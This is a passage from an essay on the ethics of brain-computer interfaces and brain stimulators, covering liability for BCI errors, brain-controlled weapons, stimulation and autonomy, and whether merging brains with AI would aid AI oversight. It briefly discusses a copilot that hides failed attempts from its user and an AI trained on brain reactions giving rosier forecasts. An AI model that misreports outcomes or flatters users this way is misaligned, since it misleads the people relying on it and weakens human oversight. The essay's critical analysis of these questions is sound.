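Users also need to know how reliable their devices are, and their sense of control may mislead them. A copilot that turns failed attempts into successes without telling Ruth could give her an inflated idea of her own control, as false feedback did for Alimardani's participants. If she then trusted the arm with hot tea, the people who designed the feedback would share the blame for any accident. Schönau proposes matching liability to how much control each type of BCI gives its user. This is sensible if researchers measure control by testing the device rather than by asking users how much control they feel.

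### What the public thinks

In a 2018 survey of 1,000 adults in Germany, 76.1% agreed that the user is responsible for actions carried out through a BCI, and 5.8% disagreed (Schmid, Friedrich and colleagues, 2021, *Thoughts Unlocked by Technology*). A smaller majority, 69.1%, agreed that such an action is still a human action.

These answers are weak evidence about cases like the spilled tea. Only 7.6% of the respondents said they had tried a BCI, and most had just learned about the technology from a two-minute video that showed a paralysed person controlling a robotic arm and a woman flying a drone. The question about responsibility didn't mention a misreading, an AI copilot or an unwanted impulse. The 76.1% also includes 22% who agreed only slightly. People may have been agreeing, reasonably, that someone who deliberately flies a drone with her brain is responsible for where it goes.

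Schmid and colleagues note that BCI users they had interviewed earlier tended to deny responsibility, at least for unsuccessful or harmful actions. This could be self-serving or reflect experience with devices that don't do what people want. We can't tell which from the users' sense of agency, because people disown actions that don't match what they intended, whether or not they were careless.

Blaming the device isn't always good for users either. *Using brain-computer interfaces*, a review of social research, describes interviews with people who had brain stimulators. One concern was that a user might feel less accountable if others held the device responsible for what the user did or expressed. If people treat unwelcome sentences from someone like Ruth as the machine's output, they may also stop accepting her promises or refusals.

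### Who should answer for the tea?

Tracing can help separate the possible causes of the accident. It is the condition that a machine's actions lead back to someone who understands both the machine and their own responsibility for it.

| What happened | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| Ruth deliberately threw the tea | Ruth |
| The arm often misread her when she was tired, and she knew this | Ruth, at least partly |
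| Her clinician set the arm to respond to very weak signals and didn't warn her | The clinician |
| The manufacturer changed the decoder overnight without testing or announcing the change | The manufacturer |
| The arm made a rare error that nobody could reasonably have foreseen | Perhaps nobody is to blame |

Real accidents may have several of these causes at once. The knowledge needed to prevent them is also divided, much as it was between the weapon's programmers and its commander. The manufacturer knows how the decoder works, the clinician knows Ruth's condition, and only Ruth knows what she is attempting. Each might reasonably assume that another has checked whether the arm is safe for hot drinks.

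To close the gap, the manufacturer has to tell the clinician how often and under what conditions the arm fails, and the clinician has to make sure Ruth understands what this means for her. If they do this and she ignores the warning, it is fair to trace the accident to her. Asking her to sign a form that accepts responsibility is no substitute, because signing it won't give her the understanding that tracing requires.

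The visitor may deserve compensation for the burn even if nobody is to blame. Product liability law in many countries can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. This can be fair because the manufacturer can insure against rare failures more easily than Ruth can. However, compensating the visitor doesn't establish who threw the tea.

### Weapons controlled by brain signals

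The stakes are much higher if the machine is a weapon. In *Merging man and machine* (*International Review of the Red Cross*, 2025), Koecke asks whether soldiers could lawfully control weapons through BCIs. She imagines a machine gun on an unmanned vehicle with two possible control systems.

With the first system, a soldier searches for targets through the vehicle's camera and fires by deliberately imagining that he is pressing a button. The second system shows him images in rapid succession, each for 200 to 500 milliseconds. When he sees what looks like a target, his brain reacts before he is consciously aware of it, and this reaction fires the gun. He can disconnect at any time, but he doesn't decide on each shot.

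Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether new weapons and means of warfare are lawful. Koecke argues that the soldier becomes part of the weapon system in both cases, because the system can't work without his brain. The soldier also remains a combatant with legal duties. States must therefore review the soldier and the machine together and assess whether they can comply with two rules. *Distinction* forbids attacks on civilians, and *proportionality* forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

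She concludes that the deliberate system can be lawful because the soldier can hesitate and look again, as with other remote weapons. She borrows an example from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, in which a man without a uniform fires a rifle near some soldiers to shoot a wolf that took one of his goats. A system that fires at the brain's first reaction might kill him before the soldier has a chance to look again and spare him.

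Koecke cites a 2017 study in which people had to target everyone carrying a gun and no one else. Median error rates were between 5% and 12%, depending on the set-up. Even the lower rate could be disastrous where most people are unarmed. If 10 people out of 200 carried guns and the system misjudged 5% of each group, it would fire at nine or ten armed people and about as many unarmed ones.

Koecke argues that testing each soldier until his immediate reactions reliably agree with his later, considered judgement would not be enough, because the law also requires constant care to spare civilians throughout an operation. Letting the same soldier decide consciously is also an obvious precaution. An autonomous weapon might conceivably distinguish targets better than a human, but she argues that a soldier's subconscious reaction can at best match his own deliberate decision.

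The subconscious system would be faster, which could matter in battle. Koecke answers that a ban would slow both sides equally, and that an army can't justify the system by a faster pace of war that it helped create. Her first answer is weak if the enemy ignores the ban. Her second is stronger, but it doesn't help an army that obeyed the rules and now faces a faster opponent.

Her final test is whether the soldier has meaningful human control. He can learn how the system works, choose when to use it and set limits on it. But he can't veto a particular shot, because the signal that fires the gun comes before he knows he has reacted. She concludes that the subconscious system violates distinction and proportionality, and is therefore unlawful from the outset.

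The lack of a veto is not enough on its own to support Koecke's argument, since Wood's anti-tank weapon also fires without one. Her argument is stronger when she compares the two BCI systems, because an army that could use the deliberate system would have to justify giving up the soldier's judgement to gain a fraction of a second. She acknowledges that other lawyers might apply the duty of precaution only to particular attacks. On that view, an army could lawfully develop the subconscious system but would have to take constant care when using it.

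If the gun killed the man who shot the wolf, it would still be unclear who had committed a crime, because war crimes generally require intent and knowledge, and the soldier never decided to kill this man. Koecke leaves criminal responsibility for later work. In *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*, Afina (2019) also calls for research on how BCIs connected to AI would affect the assessment of intent and knowledge.

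The soldier's own account might not help much. He had been looking for armed men and the gun fired at one. Because that result would match what he was trying to do, he might sincerely feel that he had chosen to shoot. Investigators would do better to ask what he, his commander and the officials who approved the weapon knew about its errors before he switched it on.

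## Are wishes changed by a brain stimulator still the person's own?

A brain-controlled gun might fire before the soldier has decided to shoot. A patient with a brain stimulator can take as long as she likes to decide, but the device may change how much she cares about the outcome.

In *deep brain stimulation* (DBS), a surgeon places thin electrodes deep in the brain and connects them to a battery-powered pulse generator under the skin. The aim is to correct an abnormal pattern of activity in a particular brain circuit. According to *The Clinical and Ethical Practice of Neuromodulation* (Christen and Müller, 2017), more than 130,000 people had received this treatment, most of them for movement disorders.

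Conventional stimulation is constant, whereas a closed-loop device adjusts the current by itself. The clinician chooses the brain signal it tracks, the signal level at which it responds, and the range of current it can deliver. The patient consents once to this arrangement, not to each adjustment.

### Adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease

*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large home trial of closed-loop, or adaptive, stimulation. The trial enrolled 68 people with Parkinson's disease who were already stable on constant stimulation, and it tested two modes. In single-threshold mode, the device reacts quickly when a brain rhythm linked to stiffness and slowness crosses a set level. In dual-threshold mode, it changes the current over several minutes to keep the rhythm between two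 levels.

The researchers counted a mode as successful for a patient if daily time with good movement fell by less than two hours compared with constant stimulation. By that standard, dual-threshold mode succeeded for 91% of patients and single-threshold mode for 79%. The result shows that the device could adjust itself without making most of these patients much worse, but not that it made them better.

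Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (2026) that the researchers chose the two-hour limit after the fact. The researchers also left about a third of the 68 patients out of the analysis because they couldn't tolerate adaptive stimulation or had too weak a brain signal. In dual-threshold mode, 22 patients had more hours of good movement than with constant stimulation, and 13 had fewer. Movement and heartbeats can contaminate the signal, so a device may raise or lower the current for no medical reason.

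About 45% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation although it gave them fewer hours of good movement. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that these patients may have valued steadier symptoms, fewer side effects or a greater sense of control. A patient can reasonably prefer a predictable day to an extra hour of good movement. Stimulation may also have influenced the preference itself, and a movement diary can't rule that out.

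*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, followed eight patients at home for two weeks in each mode. Their average well-being improved with adaptive stimulation, and six chose to keep it. The patients knew which mode they were using, so their expectations may have influenced these results.

### One patient with depression

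The best-known result for depression comes from one patient, a 36-year-old woman who had been depressed since childhood. Drugs and electroconvulsive therapy had not helped her. Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (*Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, 2021) first implanted ten temporary electrodes in her brain and recorded its activity for ten days while she rated her mood. Fast activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, was stronger when her symptoms were worse. Stimulating a different region, part of the brain's reward circuitry, improved her symptoms.

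The team then implanted a permanent device that delivered six seconds of stimulation to the reward region whenever the amygdala signal crossed a set level. The signal crossed that level 468 times a day on average, so the researchers capped the treatment at 300 bursts a day, or 30 minutes, to protect her sleep. She couldn't feel the bursts. Stronger or differently placed stimulation that she could feel sometimes worked less well.

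The woman's score on a standard depression scale fell from 33 to 14 after 12 days of treatment. Several months later it was below 10, which counts as remission. Sarah, as The Swaddle's *Brain Implant Offers Hope For Treatment‑Resistant Depression* calls her, said her old thoughts still came up but "the cycle stops".

One patient can't show how often this works. Sarah didn't know the stimulation settings, but her clinicians sometimes did, which may have influenced the result. Five years later, the review *Closed-loop neuromodulation* still leads its discussion of depression with her case. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes a trial that will compare closed-loop with fixed stimulation without telling patients which they are getting.

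That comparison matters because constant stimulation has looked much better in studies without a control group. *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression* (Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg, 2025) cites a pooled analysis in which half of 275 patients were long-term responders. *Deep Brain Stimulation Yields Improvements in Refractory Depression* (HealthDay, 2025) reports a similar response rate among 26 patients who all knew they were receiving stimulation. But the slides *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression* (Krystal, Chang and colleagues) summarise two trials that compared real stimulation with sham. In the first, with 29 patients, 20% responded to real stimulation and 14% to sham. In the second, with 90 patients, 20% responded to real stimulation and 17% to sham. Neither difference was statistically significant. Krystal and colleagues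 attribute this to using the same brain target for every patient, and hope that choosing the target and timing for each patient will work better.

### Manic and mobile, or clear-headed and disabled

In 2004, the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose stimulator let him move but left him with mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy in which people can overlook risks. Medication did not control the mania. With the stimulation off, he could think clearly again but was severely disabled.

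Doctors judged the patient competent to decide about his treatment only when the stimulation was off, so they asked him then. He could live in a nursing home without stimulation or in a psychiatric hospital with it. He chose stimulation and entered the hospital under legal commitment.

The man had a better claim to choose when he was clear-headed, because only then could he understand and compare life with and without stimulation. That doesn't make his unstimulated state his "true" self. He had Parkinson's disease in that state, and the prospect of being helpless presumably influenced him strongly. But wanting to avoid helplessness is a good reason for a choice, and being strongly influenced by it doesn't make someone incompetent to decide.

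In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't act on what he will want when he hears the Sirens. The Dutch patient did nearly the reverse when, while still able to reason, he chose a condition that would impair his reasoning because it offered other things he valued. If he later said, while manic, that he was delighted with his decision, his doctors would have had little reason to treat this as fresh consent. But his happiness would still have mattered to how well his life was going.

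His doctors could also, in principle, have turned the stimulator off from time to time and asked him again. This would have temporarily brought back his disability, and he might have resisted having it turned off while he was manic. But a person's decision to live without decision-making capacity seems easier to respect if they occasionally get the chance to reverse it.

The philosophers Felicitas Kraemer and Walter Glannon interpret the case differently. Kraemer thinks the man may have chosen stimulation because he felt authentic with it and alienated from himself without it. She argues that authenticity and autonomy can conflict, since someone may feel most like himself in a state in which he isn't competent to decide. Glannon thinks the case is about autonomy and contains a paradox, because the man made an autonomous decision to give up his capacity to make later ones, including the decision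 whether to continue the treatment.

Richter objects that Kraemer is speculating, because there is no testimony from the man about feeling authentic. This seems right, and a simpler explanation for the man's choice is that he wanted to move. Glannon's reading doesn't depend on guessing what the man felt. The paradox is less strange than it sounds, because everyone who agrees to a general anaesthetic also gives up the capacity to decide. But anaesthesia wears off within hours, whereas this man's mania would last as long as the stimulation did.

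### What patients report

Most patients never face such a stark choice, and interviews give a better idea of ordinary experience. Schüpbach and colleagues studied 29 people with Parkinson's disease in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease: a distressed mind in a repaired body?* (2006). Many had trouble adjusting to life after surgery, even though they could move much better. One said "I feel like a robot", and another "I feel like an electric doll".

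The philosopher Françoise Baylis discusses the view that such remarks reveal a threat to agency, because the patient's actions come from manipulation of her brain and not from her own intentions. But a patient could also feel like a robot because she has wires in her body, or because a technician can change how she walks. A sudden recovery after years of illness can also be hard to get used to. Patients often take less medication after surgery, which may affect how they feel.

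A device can make someone feel estranged without stimulating the brain. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the 15 people in the first trial of an implant that predicted epileptic seizures. The implant recorded brain activity and warned patients through a handheld unit so they could take medication or get somewhere safe.

Four of the six patients felt more confident. One of them saw the device as part of her and said "with this device I found myself". A fifth patient ignored the device. The sixth had always avoided thinking of herself as epileptic, and the device's constant beeping and red light made her feel sick all the time. She said it made her feel she "had no control", and she became depressed, as she had been before the trial.

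Since this implant delivered no current, her distress must have come from the information it gave her and what that meant to her. Feeling estranged is therefore weak evidence that a device has directly altered someone's wishes. Feeling more like oneself doesn't prove autonomy either. The patient who felt she had found herself also said that "nothing could stop me", which Gilbert and colleagues think may show a distorted view of her abilities.

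Gilbert and colleagues warn that six interviews can't show how common such reactions are. They suggest that doctors may decline to implant patients who already struggle with how their illness affects their self-image, at least until more is known. That would be a heavy restriction to base on one patient's experience. Their other proposal, to prepare patients and families for possible changes in how patients see themselves, is easier to justify because it denies no one treatment.

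### Does stimulation change personality?

Philosophers often cite cases like the manic patient as evidence that stimulation changes who people are. Gilbert, the epilepsy study's lead author, later challenged this claim with two colleagues in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*. They reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found a growing theoretical literature on changes to personality and the self, but very few studies that gathered evidence of such changes from patients. Robyn Bluhm and colleagues also criticise the focus on extreme cases, and would rather study the common difficulties patients have in adjusting to treatment.

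Few people now deny that stimulation can have psychiatric side effects. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a systematic review of patients with Parkinson's disease, lists disorders including depression, mania, psychosis, anxiety, suicidal thoughts and hypersexuality. It also cites studies in which patients controlled their impulses better. In *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders*, Cyron (2016) thinks researchers were slow to investigate these effects. Large patient series from experienced centres tend to show milder ones.

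These positions are compatible. Mania is a recognisable disorder that can begin when a stimulator is on and end when it is off. A lasting change in someone's values is harder to establish, because researchers need to know what the person valued before surgery and must separate the effects of the current from those of the disease, the drugs and the experience of getting better. There are too few such studies to tell whether these changes are common or rare. Either way, a patient with a stimulator needs a way to think about a wish that may have come from it.

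### A map of agency and three levels of autonomy

Andreas Schönau and colleagues proposed a practical way to investigate such changes in *Mapping the Dimensions of Agency* (2021). They divide agency into four dimensions and connect each to an ability that researchers can ask patients about:

- *Responsibility* involves intentional control over an action with a goal.
- *Privacy* involves negotiating how much access other people have to you.
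- *Authenticity* involves connecting your past, present and future into a continuous self.
- *Trust* involves interpreting what your senses tell you about your body's position.

One of their questions is whether a patient trusts herself when using the device. The four dimensions can affect each other, since someone who doubts that she caused an action may also doubt that it was in character. The map separates problems that patients might otherwise lump together, but it relies on what they can notice and report, and Sarah couldn't feel the bursts that treated her depression.

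Schönau and colleagues treat agency as more basic than autonomy, because a device can affect a person's ability to choose and act before anyone asks whether her choices are autonomous. Richter argues instead that agency depends on autonomy, which he defines as the ability to take a stance towards what one does. He thinks that without this ability, human behaviour would be no more an action than sugar dissolving in water.

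Part of this disagreement is about words. Richter says that a brainwashed person still acts autonomously in a limited sense, because she pursues goals and chooses how to reach them. Most philosophers would call her actions intentional but not autonomous. He can say this because he distinguishes three levels of autonomy, which he takes from the philosopher Christoph Hubig:

| Level | What it involves | Example | Can a device take it over? |
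|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Choosing the means to a given goal | A driver-assistance system | Almost completely, within limits |
| Strategic | Choosing or ranking goals within a wider aim | A self-driving car that picks a detour | Partly, if people can intervene and stop it |
| Moral | Recognising a goal or principle as one's own reason | Keeping a promise because one made it | No |

Richter concludes that a patient can hand operational and strategic tasks to a device without losing moral autonomy, provided that her own autonomy stays the same or increases. A heart pacemaker, for example, controls a vital function without her input, and she is freer because of it. For strategic tasks, she must also be able to understand, assess, challenge or interrupt what the device does. Unlike the map, Richter's account gives designers a rule about which tasks a device may perform.

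### A stimulator that alters motivation

Schönau and colleagues invented a patient called Cora, whose closed-loop stimulator treats her depression. She attends a funeral, where sadness is appropriate, but the device responds only to her brain activity and may stimulate her to lift her mood. Richter thinks such a device makes strategic decisions about Cora's life without information about what is happening in it. He would like her to approve each stimulation, but concedes that this is impractical when it happens several times a day. Sarah would have had to answer up to 300 requests a day. An off switch would help Cora at the funeral, but she couldn't always predict when she would grieve.

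Ruth's stimulator, which raises the current when it detects signs of low mood, is a harder test. Its only task is to keep a brain signal within limits that her clinician set, so by that measure it works at the operational level, like a pacemaker. But if the current makes several days of sickness a month seem bearable, it affects which goals she adopts and what she counts as a reason. It then changes the person who makes the strategic and moral decisions, even though it makes none of them itself. Richter's levels therefore have to apply to a device's effects on the patient as well as to its tasks.

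His condition that the patient can challenge or interrupt the device also becomes less reliable. Even with full access to the controls, Ruth needs some motivation to do either, and the device alters her motivation. If it makes her content, she has little reason to question it. If she switches it off and her depression returns, she may lack the will to switch it on again.

Richter considers a patient who says before surgery that doctors should remove the implant if it gravely changes her personality, but later wants to keep it. He would let advance instructions guide doctors when a patient can no longer decide, as in untreatable mania. But he thinks removing the implant from a patient who has "only" changed would intrude too far on her autonomy. It would be wrong to force brain surgery on a competent person. But the device may have produced her wish to keep it, as Ruth's device may have produced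 her gladness. Lowering the current for a few days would be much less intrusive than surgery and could show her whether she still wants the implant.

### Compared with drugs and psychotherapy

Drugs also change what people want without giving them reasons. Some Parkinson's drugs that imitate dopamine can cause compulsive gambling in people who never gambled before. Patients on antidepressants can't feel the drug working from moment to moment. So brain stimulators aren't the first treatments to affect motivation directly, or to do so without the patient noticing.

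Psychotherapy works more like advice. A therapist may suggest that Ruth is mistaken in thinking she is a burden, and Ruth can disagree. Therapists also influence people through warmth and authority, so the contrast isn't absolute. The treatments can work together. Sarah said the device "augments the therapy and self-care I've learned".

| | Antidepressant | Psychotherapy | Constant stimulation | Closed-loop stimulation |
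|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual time to work | Weeks | Weeks or longer | Often months | Within a day for Sarah |
| Works mainly through the patient's understanding | No | Yes | No | No |
| Responds to her state from moment to moment | No | Yes, during sessions | No | Yes |

One difference is that brain stimulation can change a patient faster than other treatments do. Krystal and colleagues note that treatments for depression generally take four to eight weeks to work, whereas Sarah's scores dropped sharply by the morning after her stimulation began. A patient who changes slowly has time to notice the change and talk about it, but an effect that starts and fades quickly makes it easier to compare the patient with and without stimulation, as the Dutch patient's doctors did.

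The more important difference is that closed-loop stimulation responds to how the patient is doing without involving her understanding. A therapist talks with her about a bad day, whereas the stimulator may act just when something is upsetting her.

This could affect Ruth's decision about her drug, because the sickness it causes probably lowers her mood. If her stimulator responds by raising the current, it will dull her unhappiness most on the days when the drug makes her sickest. That unhappiness is part of her evidence about whether the drug is worth taking. Depression might also exaggerate her unhappiness, and Richter cites research suggesting that ordinary sadness and clinical depression are hard to tell apart in the brain, so the device may treat both alike.

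Ruth's doctor could check whether this is happening if her stimulator counts its bursts, as Sarah's did. Many more bursts on sick days than on other days would suggest that Ruth's new tolerance for the drug depends partly on the stimulation. She might still be glad to have that tolerance, but she should know what it may depend on before she decides.

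## Would connecting brains to AI help people control it?

Ruth's stimulator treats an illness. Some technologists want healthy people to connect their brains to computers as well, because they think humans will otherwise lose control of AI.

### The case for merging

Elon Musk has described Neuralink's long-term purpose as a connection to the brain "such that we can be symbiotic with AI". Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quote him as saying that people have "a bandwidth problem", because they can't communicate fast enough through their fingers. (*Bandwidth* is the rate at which a channel can carry information.)

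Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a broader argument in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He expected conflict if humans and a more capable AI both wanted to be the dominant species, and thought that merging was probably the best outcome for humans. He used the term loosely, so merging could mean electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. He later co-founded Merge Labs, which launched in January 2026 with money from OpenAI. The company aims to connect to neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of implanted electrodes.

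The most explicit version of the argument is Pugnet's manifesto *Phase Lock* (October 2026). It distinguishes two ways to achieve *alignment*, which means getting AI to pursue what people want. *Alignment-by-control* constrains the machine from outside, while *alignment-by-integration* connects human values and intentions directly to the machine. Pugnet thinks control can work for the next few years but only integration will last, because AI keeps improving while people still direct it through keyboards and screens. He expects people to lose their say for good if they miss the chance to set the terms of integration.

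The case for integration has some merit. Maya approved most of the insurance system's mistakes although she had full authority to reject them, and a faster and more capable system would be even harder to supervise. But the case depends on four separate claims: that human communication is the bottleneck, that BCIs can widen it, that AI can learn what people want from brain recordings, and that closer coupling would leave people in charge.

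### Is human communication too slow?

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the game Twenty Questions, 20 good questions can identify one of about a million things (2^20). Choosing one of those things therefore carries 20 bits, and a player who chooses in a few seconds does so at 10 bits per second or less.

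For typing, they start with an expert who types 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, because a reader can often guess the next letter. The rate is therefore:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

The calculation leaves out how hard the typist hits each key, since that doesn't change the text. Meister told The Transmitter that ten bits amounts to about 1,000 different strings of letters the typist could produce in the next second.

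Musk would presumably answer that her fingers slow her down. Zheng and Meister test this with people who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded, so most of the movement comes after they have taken in the information. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and one record holder inspected it for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second. He took in the cube about as slowly as people type, so his hands weren't the main limit.

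The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. Zheng and Meister list rates of up to 50 for recognising objects and 39 for speech in 17 languages, although they calculate only 13 for English narration at 160 words a minute. Much of the gap between the two speech estimates comes from how researchers measure predictability. The higher one is based on how well one syllable predicts the next, while the lower one is based on a listener who uses much more of the context. By either estimate, speaking is at most a few times faster than typing.

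The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei calls the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but thinks counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). This is a good objection to the claim that a whole person processes information at 10 bits per second. It gives less support to Musk's argument, because the adjustments that keep someone upright aren't instructions they are waiting to give a computer.

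A more relevant objection is that all these measurements rely on what people do with their bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that a faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist and says its size is an open question. Zheng and Meister think the feeling of having such a stream is an illusion. We could think any of about 1,000 things in the next second, so it seems as if we could think them all, but we think them one at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves in sequence, although evaluating them all at once would be a huge advantage. The evidence favours a limit on how fast people think over a limit on how fast they move, though it can't rule out a modest gain from bypassing the body.

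A modest gain in speed wouldn't add much control. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions a second, each carrying one bit. Someone working at 10 bits per second could make 1% of them. An implant that raised her speed to 50 bits per second, the top of Zheng and Meister's range, would let her make 5%, leaving 950 a second to the system. She would gain much more control by choosing which ten decisions come to her each second. Ruth's choice between continuing and stopping her drug carries at most one bit, and she needs time to think about it more than a faster way to communicate it.

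Pugnet answers that BCIs will eventually increase the bandwidth of the mind itself. No existing device has done so. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that nature seems to have built a speed limit into conscious thought that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass". Jiang is more hopeful about learning, and thinks stimulation could help people learn skills faster. But he doubts that anyone could upload a skill such as playing the piano, because a pattern copied from one pianist's brain would have to fit another person's hands, muscles and habits of correcting errors.

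### What implants can transmit now

Today's implants are slower than a healthy person's hands. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) gives 8 bits per second for a Neuralink user moving a cursor, compared with about 10 for an ordinary mouse. Zheng and Meister give 1.5 bits per second for an implant that decodes attempted handwriting. Live in the Future's *110 Characters Per Minute, 1.6% Errors* reports that a BrainGate participant typed 22 words a minute, which is 1.8 bits per second at 1 bit per character. By the same conversion, Casey Harrell's average of 56 words a minute is 4.7 bits per second.

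| Method | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|
| Implant, attempted handwriting | 1.5 |
| Implant, attempted typing | 1.8 |
| Implant, Harrell's speech at home | 4.7 |
| Implant, Neuralink cursor | 8 |
| Ordinary mouse | 10 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| English narration | 13 |

The cursor and mouse figures come from selecting targets on a screen, so they are only roughly comparable with the text figures. Still, the table shows that Harrell communicates about eight times faster with his implant than he did through interpreters, while a healthy person who swapped her keyboard for it would slow down. If she wants to go faster than typing, she can dictate, and Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk could just use a telephone.

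Discussions of BCIs often cite a much higher number, from *SONIC*, a preprint that reports more than 200 bits per second for an implant made by the company Paradromics. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* treats this as a demonstration of what invasive devices can achieve. The researchers played rapid sequences of tones to sheep, recorded from the part of the brain that processes sound, and trained a neural network to identify the tones. So the experiment measured how much information about a sound the implant could pick up, and the sheep didn't have to choose or express anything. Paradromics cautions against expecting performance on this test to carry over directly to other uses.

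Matt Angle, who heads Paradromics, doesn't dispute that people decide slowly. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he concedes that the finding undermines stories in which BCIs free a fast mind from a slow body. He still defends high-capacity implants, because a decoder needs detailed recordings to extract a simple intention reliably, just as a speed camera needs a sharp photograph to read the few characters on a number plate. This fits Ruth's case, where a clearer signal stopped the language model from turning "stop" into "start".

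Angle also argues that people care about more than getting a task done. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each decision carries one bit of information, but a player who only said "left" while a robot threw the ball would miss the fun. He therefore objects to Zheng and Meister's suggestion that most paralysed people could direct machines with a few spoken commands. Many of them want to feel that they are moving the arm themselves.

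This is a good reason to build better implants for disabled people, but it doesn't show that healthy people need implants to control AI. A richer experience of moving a robotic arm doesn't help anyone supervise a system that makes decisions faster than they can follow.

Jiang identifies another limit, which is how quickly a person can confirm what an implant detects. A more capable implant might detect a word that someone has thought of but not chosen, or a movement she is preparing but will cancel. These become her communication only when she recognises them as what she wants to express and approves them. Suppose a future decoder could draft 100 ten-word sentences a minute from Ruth's brain activity. If she reads 250 words a minute, she can check 25 of them. The other 75 must either wait or go out without her approval, which would make her seem to communicate faster but give her less control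 over what she says. Jiang expects large early gains from BCIs, especially where they bypass damaged nerves, and smaller gains as confirmation becomes the bottleneck.

If Pugnet is right that outside control will hold for only a few years, there is also little time for BCIs to help, and only about 150 people have an implanted one so far. AE Studio, a technology company, began working on BCIs in 2021 in the hope of increasing human agency, but later moved into alignment research because it thought BCIs were unlikely to arrive in time. AI might speed up implant development, but surgeons would still have to put the implants in, and trials that look for long-term harm take years.

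### Can brain signals teach AI what people want?

BCIs might help people control AI by providing more data to train it on, even if they don't let anyone communicate faster. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* distinguishes this use from enhancing people's intelligence and from merging with AI. Developers now train chatbots partly on people's ratings of which of two answers they prefer. These ratings give little information about why someone preferred an answer. Recording a person's brain activity while they read might show which sentence annoyed or confused them, without their having to do anything extra.

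Thorsten Zander is the boldest advocate of this approach. He introduced the idea of *passive* BCIs, which read a person's mental state without any effort on their part. In Existential Hope's *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here’s how*, he calls his work "the only promising technology that could really solve the alignment problem". He co-founded a company that develops such devices, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. Pugnet also wants AI to learn values directly from the brain rather than infer them from what people write and make.

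But people's reactions can differ from their values. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would probably respond strongly to the drug he wants to be free of, and a system trained to produce that response would offer him more of it. Similarly, if Ruth reads an honest forecast that her drug will probably gain her only a few weeks, she may be distressed but still want the truth she asked for. An AI system that learned to avoid causing distress would give her rosier forecasts. Ratings already have this weakness, since users of Claude gave above-average approval to conversations that risked weakening their judgement. Brain signals could make it worse, because they can register a reaction before the person can reflect on it.

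Reflection is brain activity too, so in principle a good enough recording may capture Ruth's considered view along with her distress. But researchers would need to know which pattern is which, and the obvious way to find out is to ask her. Sarah's doctors found the signal for her low mood by comparing recordings with her own ratings. If researchers check the signal against Ruth's considered answers, AI developers could often just use those answers.

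A commenter on *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment* makes a more ambitious proposal. Scientists would use data about brains and behaviour to work out how humans make decisions, then give that procedure to an AI system instead of a constant stream of reactions. This would avoid mistaking a craving for a value, provided the procedure included how people criticise and revise their desires. But it would require a far better understanding of the brain than anyone has and, like the preference predictor, could only predict Ruth's decision.

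Pugnet also proposes using the brain as a blueprint for an aligned intelligence, which seems the weakest of his suggestions. Human brains are the only known source of human values, but tyrants and swindlers have them too, so copying the design wouldn't ensure that the copy cared about anyone else.

Anna Wexler, who studies the ethics of consumer neurotechnology at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks that current neural data reveal little about a person. If she is right, it is too early to fear that a headband will expose its wearer's private thoughts or to hope that it will teach AI the wearer's values. Better recordings would give more reason for both. Zander himself warns that social networks could use unconscious brain reactions to manipulate people, and he doubts that regulation alone would stop them.

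Brain signals could still be useful in a smaller role. The brain often produces a recognisable response when something goes wrong, such as a robotic arm heading for the wrong cup. A system could pause and ask Ruth when it detects that response. She would then decide what the reaction meant, and a false alarm would delay her by a few seconds.

### Which side would lead?

Pugnet takes his title from physics and electronics, where two systems are in *phase lock* when their rhythms match. His examples include an oscillator that locks to an external force and a circuit that locks to a master reference. In both, one side sets the rhythm and the other follows. A metaphor can't prove anything about AI, but this one raises a question that is easy to miss when people speak of "integration", whether the machine would adapt to the person or the person to the machine.

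Altman's hope that a merge would avoid conflict has a similar gap, because two parties can stop fighting even if only the humans change what they want. Being part of a system also doesn't give someone influence over it. In Moon and Boudreaux's model of collective decisions, people keep control only if some decisions can't go ahead without them. A worker with an implant has no power over her AI system's decisions if it would reach the same result without her.

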